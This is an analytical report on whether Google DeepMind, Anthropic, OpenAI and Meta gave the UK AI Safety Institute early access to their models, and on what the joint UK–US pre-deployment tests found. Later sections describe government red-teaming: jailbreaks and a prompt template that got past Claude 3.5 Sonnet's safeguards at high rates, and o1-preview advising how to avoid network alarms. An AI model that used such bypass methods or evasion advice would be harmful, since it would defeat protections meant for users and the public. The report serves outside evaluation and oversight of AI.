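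Politico's finding was probably broadly right. It agrees with what Anthropic and Meta executives said on the record, and with Hogarth's account in May, when he had every reason to give a longer list if he had one. The finding is least certain for OpenAI, because unnamed sources contradict one another and no one from the company has confirmed or denied it on the record.

### The reasons that company sources gave

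Unnamed people at the companies gave several reasons for holding back. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the Politico story mentions two of them, leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported the complaint about unclear procedures and consequences. Google was among the companies that made this complaint, and it was already giving the institute access to an unreleased model, so the complaint was not merely an excuse for refusing.

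The worry about trade secrets is reasonable in itself, because a competitor would benefit from knowing that a new model exists, when it will launch and what its strengths are. The institute's staff also included people who had recently worked for rival developers. In February, Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving had joined from Google DeepMind, after earlier working at OpenAI, and that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI. A company might wonder where such people would work next, although no company is known to have raised this.

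But the kind of access at issue reveals fairly little about how a developer built a model, which weakens the companies' case. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May that testers who are given access can usually only send prompts through a programming interface and cannot examine the training data. It was criticising this access as too shallow for a proper assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic had also accepted a similar risk in the first half of 2023, when they let METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, evaluate GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release. So they could not easily have objected to outside testers in general, though they may have had more trust in a small non-profit they knew than in a new government body.

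The companies could object that testing would delay launches, since the institute was small and still designing its tests, and even a light test could take up to two weeks. That matters to a company that expects a rival to launch first. But a developer runs its own safety tests before a launch anyway, and the institute can test at the same time if it receives a nearly final version of the model early enough. Testing delays a launch mainly when the developer hands over the model late or the tests find something serious.

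There is no public record that the institute's testing delayed a launch. Later in 2024, UK AISI reported that it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests" since November 2023, so there had been some opportunity for delays. The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that there were none, because a company that delayed a launch by a few days to suit the testers would have little reason to announce it.

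A record free of delays would not be wholly reassuring either. Testing before release is useful only if the developer can act on the results, and fixing a dangerous fault may take time. In its reply to the Financial Times, the government said it "would expect" companies to take "any relevant action ahead of launching" where the institute found risks. A company can reasonably object to waiting for a slow or disorganised tester, but not to any possibility of delay, because the main purpose of the testing is to allow dangerous faults to be fixed before release.

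The complaint about procedures was the fairest of the three when the companies made it. Gale reported that they wanted clarity about what the tests were meant to achieve, as well as how long they would take. The institute had partly answered the question of purpose. Hogarth's report of 5 February listed four areas of testing:

- misuse, especially in chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks
- effects on individuals and society
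- systems that act with some independence, including any ability to copy themselves or deceive people
- the strength of a model's safeguards

The AI Safety Institute published its approach to evaluations on 9 February, but did not publish estimates of its testing times until October. In early 2024, a company planning a launch could not have learned from public sources whether to allow two weeks or two months for the tests, though officials may have told it privately.

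The consequences of a bad result were clearer than the companies suggested. The institute had no say over releases, and in February the government's spokesperson said that it would share its findings with developers "as appropriate". Companies also had little public embarrassment to fear, since the institute did not name the models in its first published results. The government still describes the arrangement as cooperative. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings help companies strengthen safeguards and make deployment decisions with the risks in mind.

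The law attached no consequences to a finding, but if a company launched a model after the institute had warned it of a serious risk, officials would know it had been warned. If harm followed, the company would find it hard to claim that no one could have foreseen it. A developer could avoid such a warning by not submitting its model. The prospect of a warning may be why companies wanted to settle the consequences in advance, though none of the unnamed sources is reported to have said so. The government could not have removed this worry by explaining its procedures more clearly.

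### How the finding spread

Other organisations repeated Politico's story without its qualifications. The Center for AI Safety told its readers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models" before deployment. This treated Anthropic's released models and the other two companies' forthcoming models alike, and the Center did not mention that the claim about OpenAI and Meta came from four unnamed people. It took the story as "a strong signal" that AI companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests, and argued for making such commitments legally binding. It later revised the opening of its piece in response to readers, but did not change its account of which developers had supplied models.

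On 17 May the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing "recent reporting", wrote that "three of the four major foundation model developers" had not provided "the requested pre-release access" for their latest models. Its researchers had spent the previous months talking to dozens of people who worked on evaluations, some of whom might have known whether the story was true, but it did not cite them on this point. Its account therefore repeats Politico's report without confirming it. The institute treated the missing access as a breach of the companies' commitments and wrote that the voluntary regime was "being strained by non-compliance". It used the claim as part of its case for laws that would compel companies to give access and let the authorities block the release of a dangerous model.

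A few days later, Computer Weekly covered the Ada Lovelace Institute's article and wrote that Politico had "revealed" that three of the four developers had failed to provide "the agreed pre-release access". It did not mention that Politico's story relied on unnamed sources. By the end of May, a committee of MPs had also taken up the matter.

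## Google DeepMind: Gemini models before and after release

Of the four developers in Politico's story, only Google DeepMind was credited with giving the institute a model before release. But by its own account, Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model of early 2025, only after its public release.

### Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, in December 2023. It did not release the largest version, Gemini Ultra, until 8 February 2024, when paying customers could use it through the Gemini Advanced chatbot. The Verge's item on the Financial Times report, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, was published the day before and described Ultra as an unreleased model that the institute had access to. If the item was right, the institute had at least some access before release.

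Neither side has published the date access began. If Google gave the institute Ultra in December, the testers had up to two months with it. If access began in the first week of February, they would barely have had time for their lightest tests.

The form of the access is also unknown, but Google has described what it gave outside testers in general. In its technical report, *Gemini* (2023, later updated to cover Gemini Advanced), Google wrote that a small set of independent groups had tested a December 2023 version of Ultra "over a number of weeks". They had "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but could not look inside the model. Some used a chat window and others a programming interface. Google advised them on the scope of the work, but each group chose its own methods and wrote its own report.

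The groups did not receive the weights or the model as it was before safety training. Those using the programming interface could turn down some of the safety filters, though Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on so that the results would reflect what ordinary users would experience. Turning down the filters did not give them helpful-only access, because filters only screen the model's inputs and outputs. The safety training that makes the model itself refuse requests was still in place.

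Google did not name the groups, so it is unclear whether the institute was among them. The subjects they covered (biological and other weapons, cyber-attacks, a model's ability to copy itself, and harm to society) are close to those on the institute's list, and Google wrote that it had considered the Bletchley Declaration when choosing testers. But a private laboratory could have covered the same subjects, and Google may have made a separate arrangement with the British government. The best guess is still that the institute had black-box access, because Clifford had told MPs in November that officials were getting models in the form the public would have.

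The institute probably examined other Gemini models besides Ultra in its first year or so. In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that Google had provided "earlier generations" of Gemini to the institute for evaluation. They did not say whether Google had provided the models before releasing them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It published no model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model and its safety tests.

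Fortune asked Google whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. According to Nolan and Kahn, a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had carried out "pre-release testing", but gave only internal evaluations as examples and did not answer the question.

The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, says in its background paper *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the technical reports Google published up to June did not name them either.

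Google answered the question in August, when a spokesperson told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and with outside experts, including the testing companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But TIME also reported that, by Google's own account, the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME paraphrased this admission and did not give the date Google shared the model. The report is still good evidence, because Google was answering a charge that it had broken its safety commitments and would have had a strong reason to mention any earlier access.

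Google's written statement was less clear about the timing. It said that "as part of our development process" its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, quoted this statement without the admission about timing. Anyone who read only that article would probably have concluded that the institute had tested the model before the public could use it. The statement may be literally true, because developers keep developing a model after release, but it was misleading about the timing, which mattered most.

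The model that Google handed over late, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the first two to reach the company's "alert threshold" for cyber-attacks, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The other was a related model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google uses these thresholds to identify models that may be approaching a "critical capability level", at which they could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. After further analysis, Google concluded that neither model had reached the critical level. It was probably right, but a government tester with classified knowledge of cyber threats could usefully have checked that judgement before launch. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own servers, so it could still have tightened the safeguards if the institute had found a fault in April or May.

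### The lawmakers' letter and Google's defence

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 parliamentarians. The online copy of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including MPs, peers such as the former defence secretary Lord Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The complaint had sympathisers in many parties, but PauseAI's volunteers had emailed MPs to ask for their support, so the signatories may not have looked into the matter separately.

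The letter's signatories accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They relied mainly on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. They also quoted a promise to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". In its background paper, PauseAI argued that Google had explicitly violated paragraph VIII but had violated only the spirit of the promise on testing.

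That distinction is fair, because "as appropriate" leaves the use of outside testers largely to the company, whereas paragraph VIII calls for an explanation in every case. But because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy paragraph VIII by announcing that no government had tested its model. The letter therefore mainly accused Google of secrecy, complaining that it would not confirm whether the institute had taken part. It was apparently written without knowledge that the institute had received the model late, a more serious fact that TIME reported in its article about the letter.

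The signatories did not mention the June 2023 pledge of "early or priority access", which fits the case better. Access after release is not early, and Google has not suggested that it was some other kind of priority access.

Google told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and that by August it had named the institute and several companies as testers, but this defence is weak because Fortune had put the question to Google directly in April and got no answer. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Naming a tester seems unlikely to do either, and Google named several in August without any obvious harm.

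Google had offered another argument in the spring, when it explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that an experimental release was a limited one, meant to gather feedback before the production launch, and that Google would publish the card at that launch. If the production launch counts as deployment, the institute may have received Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment after all. Google is not reported to have made this argument about the institute, but it could have, because it had called the earlier release "experimental".

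A developer can sensibly try out a model on a small group of users, and should not have to finish every document first, but a release to hundreds of millions of people is not a small trial. The signatories argued that once anyone on the internet can use a model, its developer has deployed it "in every meaningful sense". For the purposes of safety testing they were right, because someone who wants help with a cyber-attack gets the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one.

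The letter asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for each new model which government agencies and independent groups had tested it and exactly when. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies also appeared to have broken their commitments, and that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby in London. TIME's examples, from OpenAI and xAI, concern late or missing safety reports, so they are not evidence about the institute's access to models.

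### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon

When Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter, it volunteered the information it had withheld in the spring. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Because the post was published on launch day, "early access" almost certainly means access before launch. Google also held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, for some weeks to allow more safety evaluations. The letter may have encouraged this openness, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

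The post met only part of the letter's third demand because it named the institute but gave no dates for its tests. In the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google disclosed that outside testers had worked on "a similar earlier version" of the model. This is the "proxy" arrangement the institute had considered in 2024. Google compared the two versions with its own capability tests and found no material change. The outside findings therefore apply to the released model only if Google's comparison was sound.

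On chemical and biological weapons, the testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users but gave others little help and sometimes made them worse off. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four grades. Google attributed these results to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether any came from the institute.

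The UK government has confirmed the relationship only in general terms. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* described a new research agreement as building on "our existing work together on frontier model testing". The following month, a minister declined to say which models the institute had received, in reply to a parliamentary question that took the early access to Gemini 3 as given (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May 2026 The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini, but did not say which version of Gemini. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether early access to Gemini 3 led Google to change anything.

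Google announced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and at first released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Google wrote in its summary of the safety report, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyber-attacks. The case for an independent check was therefore stronger than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AFP reported in The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* that Google was "voluntarily" giving the US government early access, but did not mention Britain. The institute may also have received the model, since the British AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation.

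The credit Google DeepMind received in 2024 was thus for one model, and it was a poor guide to what the company would do a year later. Google appears to have decided on early access separately for each release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, provides for involving outsiders "where required or appropriate", and no British law required it. When Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro late, the only known consequences were some critical press coverage and a letter that was mainly about a different complaint.

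## Anthropic: from Claude 3 to the first published joint test

Anthropic's record on early access in 2024 started worse than Google's but was better documented by the end of the year. In early March it released Claude 3, then its most capable family of models, reportedly without letting the institute test it first. By November the British and American institutes had published a detailed report on their pre-release tests of a later Claude model.

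### Claude 3 and Clark's objection

Anthropic did test Claude 3 for severe risks itself. Its *Claude 3 Model Card* covers the assessments of catastrophic risk it had committed to in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. But according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in May 2023 and got them to agree to give the British government access to models before release. The companies then negotiated the wording "early or priority access" before he announced it. If this is right, Anthropic knew what Sunak was going to say, and the release of Claude 3 is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had agreed to.

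When Politico asked about the missed test, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The Center for AI Safety quoted this but left out his statement that the company was working with the institute on such testing, which made Clark sound more dismissive than he had been.

Clark's published remarks do not explain what was so difficult, and Anthropic is not known to have said why the institute did not get Claude 3. Security was probably part of the reason. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2023, called for outside auditors who could protect valuable intellectual property and carry out "robust but lightweight" assessments.

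Security had also strained the first talks with the British government. TIME reported that in the weeks after Sunak's June 2023 announcement, officials asked the companies for their model weights. The companies refused, since they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and did not want other governments to make the same demand. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that the request had been a mistake. By November, Clifford was telling MPs that the government's tests did not need the weights.

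The companies agreed to provide the logging-free access that Clifford described to MPs and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can give detailed experimental advice about one virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

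These disputes explain why access was slow in 2023, but they do not fully explain why it was still missing in March 2024. By then the institute had examined another developer's model. Three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that it had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before that model's release in February. Perhaps the institute's small team could not take on Claude 3 a few weeks later, or Anthropic finished the model too close to launch to hand it over. Either explanation would be reasonable, but neither Anthropic nor the institute is known to have given one of them for Claude 3.

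Anthropic's public support for outside testing made the omission more awkward. Its June 2023 proposals would have made testing by outsiders a condition of releasing an advanced model. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, its reply to the UK government before the Bletchley summit, the company wrote that democratic governments "could—and should" play a larger role in testing. It went further in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), published three weeks after Claude 3 came out, calling testing by developers "insufficient" because such testing relies on decisions by single private companies. Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing, and thought governments were especially suited to testing for threats to national security.

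The same post contains a partial defence of Clark. Anthropic argued that a test which is easy to run but inaccurate achieves little, while an accurate test that is hard to run favours companies with more money and staff. It therefore proposed practice runs before any legal requirement. But these would need a model, which the institute was asking for, and Anthropic had just released its best one based on its own tests.

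### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June

Anthropic launched its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 June 2024. It wrote in the announcement that it had "recently provided" the model to the institute for testing before deployment. The institute had completed its tests and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement the two governments had announced earlier that year. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called sharing the model "a rare move" and reported that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind until then.

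The institute tested a "near-final" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best.

In the announcement, Anthropic said that a test had taken place but not how long the institute had the model, whether the testers could switch off any safeguards, what they found, or whether the company changed anything as a result. It reported only its own conclusion that the model belonged at the same safety level as before. Hersey wrote that the institute would publish part of its results at some point, but neither side is known to have published any from the June test.

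The agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April is one likely reason for the change since March. In its March post, Anthropic had hoped that countries would develop shared standards and recognise one another's tests. Now a single test in London could inform both governments, which made it more useful to the company. The bad publicity from Politico's April story may also have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Clark told Politico for that story that the company was already working with the institute.

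Anthropic and the institute completed a test within about two months of Clark calling it "very difficult", so the obstacles were probably negotiation and preparation rather than anything fundamental. Clark's tone had also changed by August. When Anthropic signed an agreement with the American institute that month, he called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" and cited the June test as earlier work to build on, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

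### The joint test of the upgraded model

On 22 October Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* disclosed in one sentence that the British and American institutes had jointly tested the model before deployment. The institutes published their findings on 19 November, the first time they had released results from parallel testing of a model before deployment, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

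"Joint" meant that each institute ran its own tests and the two compared methods and findings. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For comparison, they ran many of the same tests on the June version of Sonnet and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action in a sealed-off virtual computer, reported the result and asked for the next step. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the cyber tests each model had ten attempts at a task, and the task counted as solved in the headline scores if any attempt succeeded. This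 makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and can keep trying until it does.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 cyber tasks for an apprentice with 1–3 years' experience | UK | 36% | 29% |
| 40 challenges from public hacking competitions | US | 32.5% | 35% |
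| 9 tasks in improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. The upgraded model solved five apprentice tasks and the June version solved four. It solved 13 competition challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. TIME later reported that the institutes had found the model better than any other they had tested at software engineering that might speed up AI research. That matches the scores, but the model's lead in the British tests was two percentage points, and the American testers found no statistically significant improvement over the June version.

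British experts also gave the model hints on some cyber tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it would need. In one task, which involved redirecting victims to a false internet address, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. In another, it failed to write a working attack even after an expert supplied the strategy and an outline of the code. These failures are better evidence than the percentages of what an unskilled attacker could have gained from the model in late 2024.

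The institutes published only US AISI's results on biology. The questions were multiple-choice and covered practical laboratory research, such as interpreting DNA sequences or correcting a faulty procedure. The model did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, and about as well as they did on reading tables. With access to specialised software, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. The institutes point out that none of these tests measured knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI had also examined the model's abilities in biology but withheld its findings. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, which UK AISI published the same month, explained that the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

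### The safeguards

The clearest findings concerned the safeguards. British testers used a jailbreak they had developed against the June version, without adapting it to the upgraded one. On a public set of harmful requests, the jailbreak had made the June version comply 98.7% of the time. The upgraded version complied 77.8% of the time on the first attempt, and at least once in five attempts on 97.8% of the requests. The jailbreak barely affected the model's performance on difficult science questions, so an attacker would not have had to accept a less capable model.

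A simple prompt template was similarly effective when the model worked as an agent, raising its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. The American institute tried four jailbreaks. With each one, at least half of the model's replies scored four or five out of five for helpfulness to someone making a harmful request. Without a jailbreak, 98% of replies got the lowest score. The upgraded model resisted one other British attack better than its predecessor, but the British testers concluded that its safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

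US AISI and UK AISI do not say when the British institute built that first jailbreak or what Anthropic knew about it. If the institute built it during the June test and told Anthropic, the company had about four months to defend against it and only partly succeeded. If the institute built it later, or did not share the details, Anthropic had less of a chance to prepare.

### What the tests could not show

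US AISI and UK AISI warn against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. The tests covered a narrow set of subjects, and the institutes tested a pre-deployment version that may have differed from the public one. They had also tuned their agents to work well with the Sonnet models, so the comparisons with OpenAI's models may be unfair. Users would have months to discover better techniques than the testers had found. Because the testers spent far less on each task than a human professional would have cost, a well-funded user might have got more out of the model.

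The institutes had the model for "a limited period" and do not say how many days that was. The mix of automated tests and some expert probing suggests what the British institute called a standard test, which takes one to two weeks, but this is a guess. The technical report shows signs of haste. British testers attempted some software tasks fewer times than planned, and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. They also had to correct errors in their cyber tests after running the full set.

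According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release. The public had to wait another four weeks, during which anyone could use the model without knowing that two governments had repeatedly broken its safeguards. Some delay is defensible, since publishing earlier would have revealed an unreleased product and staff needed time to check their work, but it need not be so long. The Star reported that in April 2026 the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. The more serious gap in the 2024 publications is that neither institute said whether Anthropic had changed anything before launch.

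### How well Clark's objection holds up

Anthropic supplied two models in the seven months after Clark's remark, so he was too pessimistic if he meant that testing before release was hard to arrange at all. The joint test largely supports another reading of his remark, that such testing was hard to do well. Two government teams with expert staff produced useful evidence about safeguards, but their capability scores were often too uncertain to separate one model from another.

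The UK AI Safety Institute acknowledged some of the same problems in October 2024, writing that an imminent launch made it hard to check the quality of its work and that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touched on national security. Depth of access was another difficulty. Anthropic let the American institute use a helpful-only version of the upgraded model, but the technical report mentions that version only as a tool for grading replies to harmful requests. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that with the access the UK institute then had, some experiments could be done only inside the companies.

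Anthropic could have handed over Claude 3 despite these problems. A rushed, partial test in February 2024 might have missed a great deal, but it could have given the company some independent findings before launch, as the joint test did in October.

Anthropic continued to argue that testing should not depend on a developer's goodwill. In the week the joint results came out, Amodei told a meeting of safety experts in San Francisco that mandatory testing would be needed within the next year or so (Miller, 2024, *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*). By June 2026 the company wanted governments to have the legal power to block dangerous models (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Britain had no such law three months later, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without supplying it to the institute.

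## OpenAI and Meta: the models of 2024

Politico's April 2024 story described both OpenAI and Meta as about to release models that the institute had not tested, but the two companies had promised different things. OpenAI was one of the three companies in the June 2023 pledge of "early or priority access", while Meta had only attended the Bletchley session on testing. OpenAI offered no public explanation in response to the story, but by September it said it had given the institute early access to a new model. Meta publicly defended its position.

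### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. Indirect but fairly strong evidence suggests that the institute did not test it before launch. In June, MLex named only Google DeepMind and Anthropic as developers understood to have supplied models to the institute. The following February, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described how the company had kept its promises from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It listed o1-preview and o1, but not GPT-4o, as models that the British and American institutes had evaluated. If the institute had tested GPT-4o before launch, OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it there.

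OpenAI let other outsiders try GPT‑4o early. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), external testers started work in early March, about two months before the launch, and more than 100 people eventually took part. OpenAI therefore already had versions that outsiders could use when Politico's sources said that the institute had no access.

But those testers had a much simpler arrangement than the one the government wanted. The first ten used an internal OpenAI tool to hold one-question conversations with an unfinished version, and much of the later work concerned the model's voice. OpenAI also turned the testers' conversations into new evaluations and sometimes used what it learned from them to generate artificial data. The British government, by contrast, had insisted that developers keep no record of its questions. An unfinished negotiation over such terms could explain why OpenAI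 included the other testers but not the institute.

There is no public record of OpenAI giving this or any other reason. In a safety update for the Seoul summit on 21 May, OpenAI (2024) listed "partnering with governments" among ten safety practices and said it was helping to pilot "government and other third party assurance". It did not mention the institute, but it acknowledged that for its next frontier model it would need "additional time for safety testing before major launches". This suggests that the company found its existing schedule too tight, though it was describing future plans and did not connect them with the British government.

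The omission is hard to reconcile with the June 2023 pledge, since GPT-4o was the kind of new model that early access would cover. OpenAI does not appear to have defended itself by saying it had offered only "priority" access.

The missed test probably did little harm. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" in three of its four categories of severe risk and borderline "medium" in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI was marking its own homework, as Sunak had put it, and government testers could not have confirmed the ratings for ministers in May. Later government tests give the ratings some support. When the two institutes compared five models on public hacking challenges at the end of the year, an August version of GPT-4o solved the fewest.

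### o1 and the joint test

In September 2024 OpenAI said it had given early access to o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The first public version, o1-preview, came out on 12 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced a formal agreement with the American institute. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI confirmed that both institutes had evaluated o1-preview, but gave no dates or findings.

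The testers later published one observation about o1-preview. The model could warn a user that a hacking technique might set off a network's alarms, and advise on how to avoid setting them off. The testers did not say whether they noticed this before or after the model's release.

Much more is public about the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The two institutes tested it and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the launch. They published the results on 18 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. That was 13 days after the release, compared with four weeks for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

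The design was similar to the Sonnet test's, except that neither institute published results on safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency helped with the US hacking tests and read through records of the model's attempts.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 challenges from public hacking competitions | US | 45% | 35% |
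| Cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
| 13 cyber tasks for an apprentice | UK | 36% | 46% |
| 9 tasks in improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The three cyber rows again use the best of ten attempts. An overview in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.

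o1 showed the clearest sign of a new ability in cryptography. In the American tests, it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them could. It solved one of these, which had taken the first human team 42 minutes, on all ten attempts, but solved another only three times and the third only once. In the British hacking tests, o1 scored slightly below the upgraded Sonnet, but the difference was within the margin of error. The gap on the apprentice tasks was ten percentage points, or about one task.

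Scores also shifted between exercises. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on the American machine-learning tasks in the first joint report and 49% in this one. A difference of that size between two models is therefore weak evidence of which is more capable.

In biology, the American institute found that o1 did worse than human experts on most types of question but about as well as they did at reading tables. On cloning problems, it matched the experts when the testers took its most common answer from 20 attempts. The model's scores usually fell when testers removed the multiple-choice options from some questions about DNA, which suggests the options had helped it. UK AISI again withheld its own biology results.

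The biggest limitation was the version of o1 that OpenAI supplied. It often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its answers, and the testers had to adjust their agents to help it recover. On one set of UK AISI tasks, which required the model to notice when its tools were faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. o1's trouble with using tools probably accounts for much of the difference. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many tests. UK AISI added that it did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

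The version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. Their absence can be useful for measuring a model's abilities, but the tests could not show how well the released model would resist misuse. The institutes did not report whether OpenAI changed anything in response to their findings.

By December 2024, OpenAI was treating government testing as routine. Its invitation to outside safety researchers, *Early access for safety testing*, listed both institutes as part of its existing testing process. About 15 months had passed between the June 2023 pledge and the first access that OpenAI publicly described as early.

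### Clegg's argument about jurisdictions

Meta had made a weaker promise than OpenAI. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) named Meta among the companies that had agreed to "collaborate on safety evaluations", a phrase that does not mention access. The Ada Lovelace Institute left Meta off its list of companies that had committed to provide models before release.

Meta released Llama 3, its main model of that spring, in April. When Politico asked about testing, Nick Clegg said that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. He did not set out the reasoning in full, but it appears to run as follows:

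1. Every government test costs a developer staff time and some secrecy, and may delay a launch.
2. Meta's models are available in many countries, and any of their governments could ask to test them.
3. If they all did, the costs would multiply, while each extra test would add little.
4. A developer should therefore deal mainly with one government, and the natural choice is that of the country where it builds its models.
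5. Meta builds its models in the United States, so it need not give them to the British institute before release.

According to the Center for AI Safety, a Meta spokesperson argued more bluntly that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. That would have been a poor reply to the British government, which was asking for voluntary help and had no regulation for Meta to comply with. Clegg's point about the practical burden is a better argument.

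The first two steps are reasonable. UK AISI accepted part of the concern when it wrote that it wanted a network of national institutes to make testing "simpler for frontier AI companies". In April 2024, however, the burden was mostly a prediction. According to TIME, Britain was the first country to reach such an access agreement with the leading developers. There is no public sign that many other governments were asking Meta for unreleased models.

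The third step is harder to defend. Under the agreement the British and American governments had reached that month, a single test could inform both. Anthropic used this arrangement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and Meta could have done the same.

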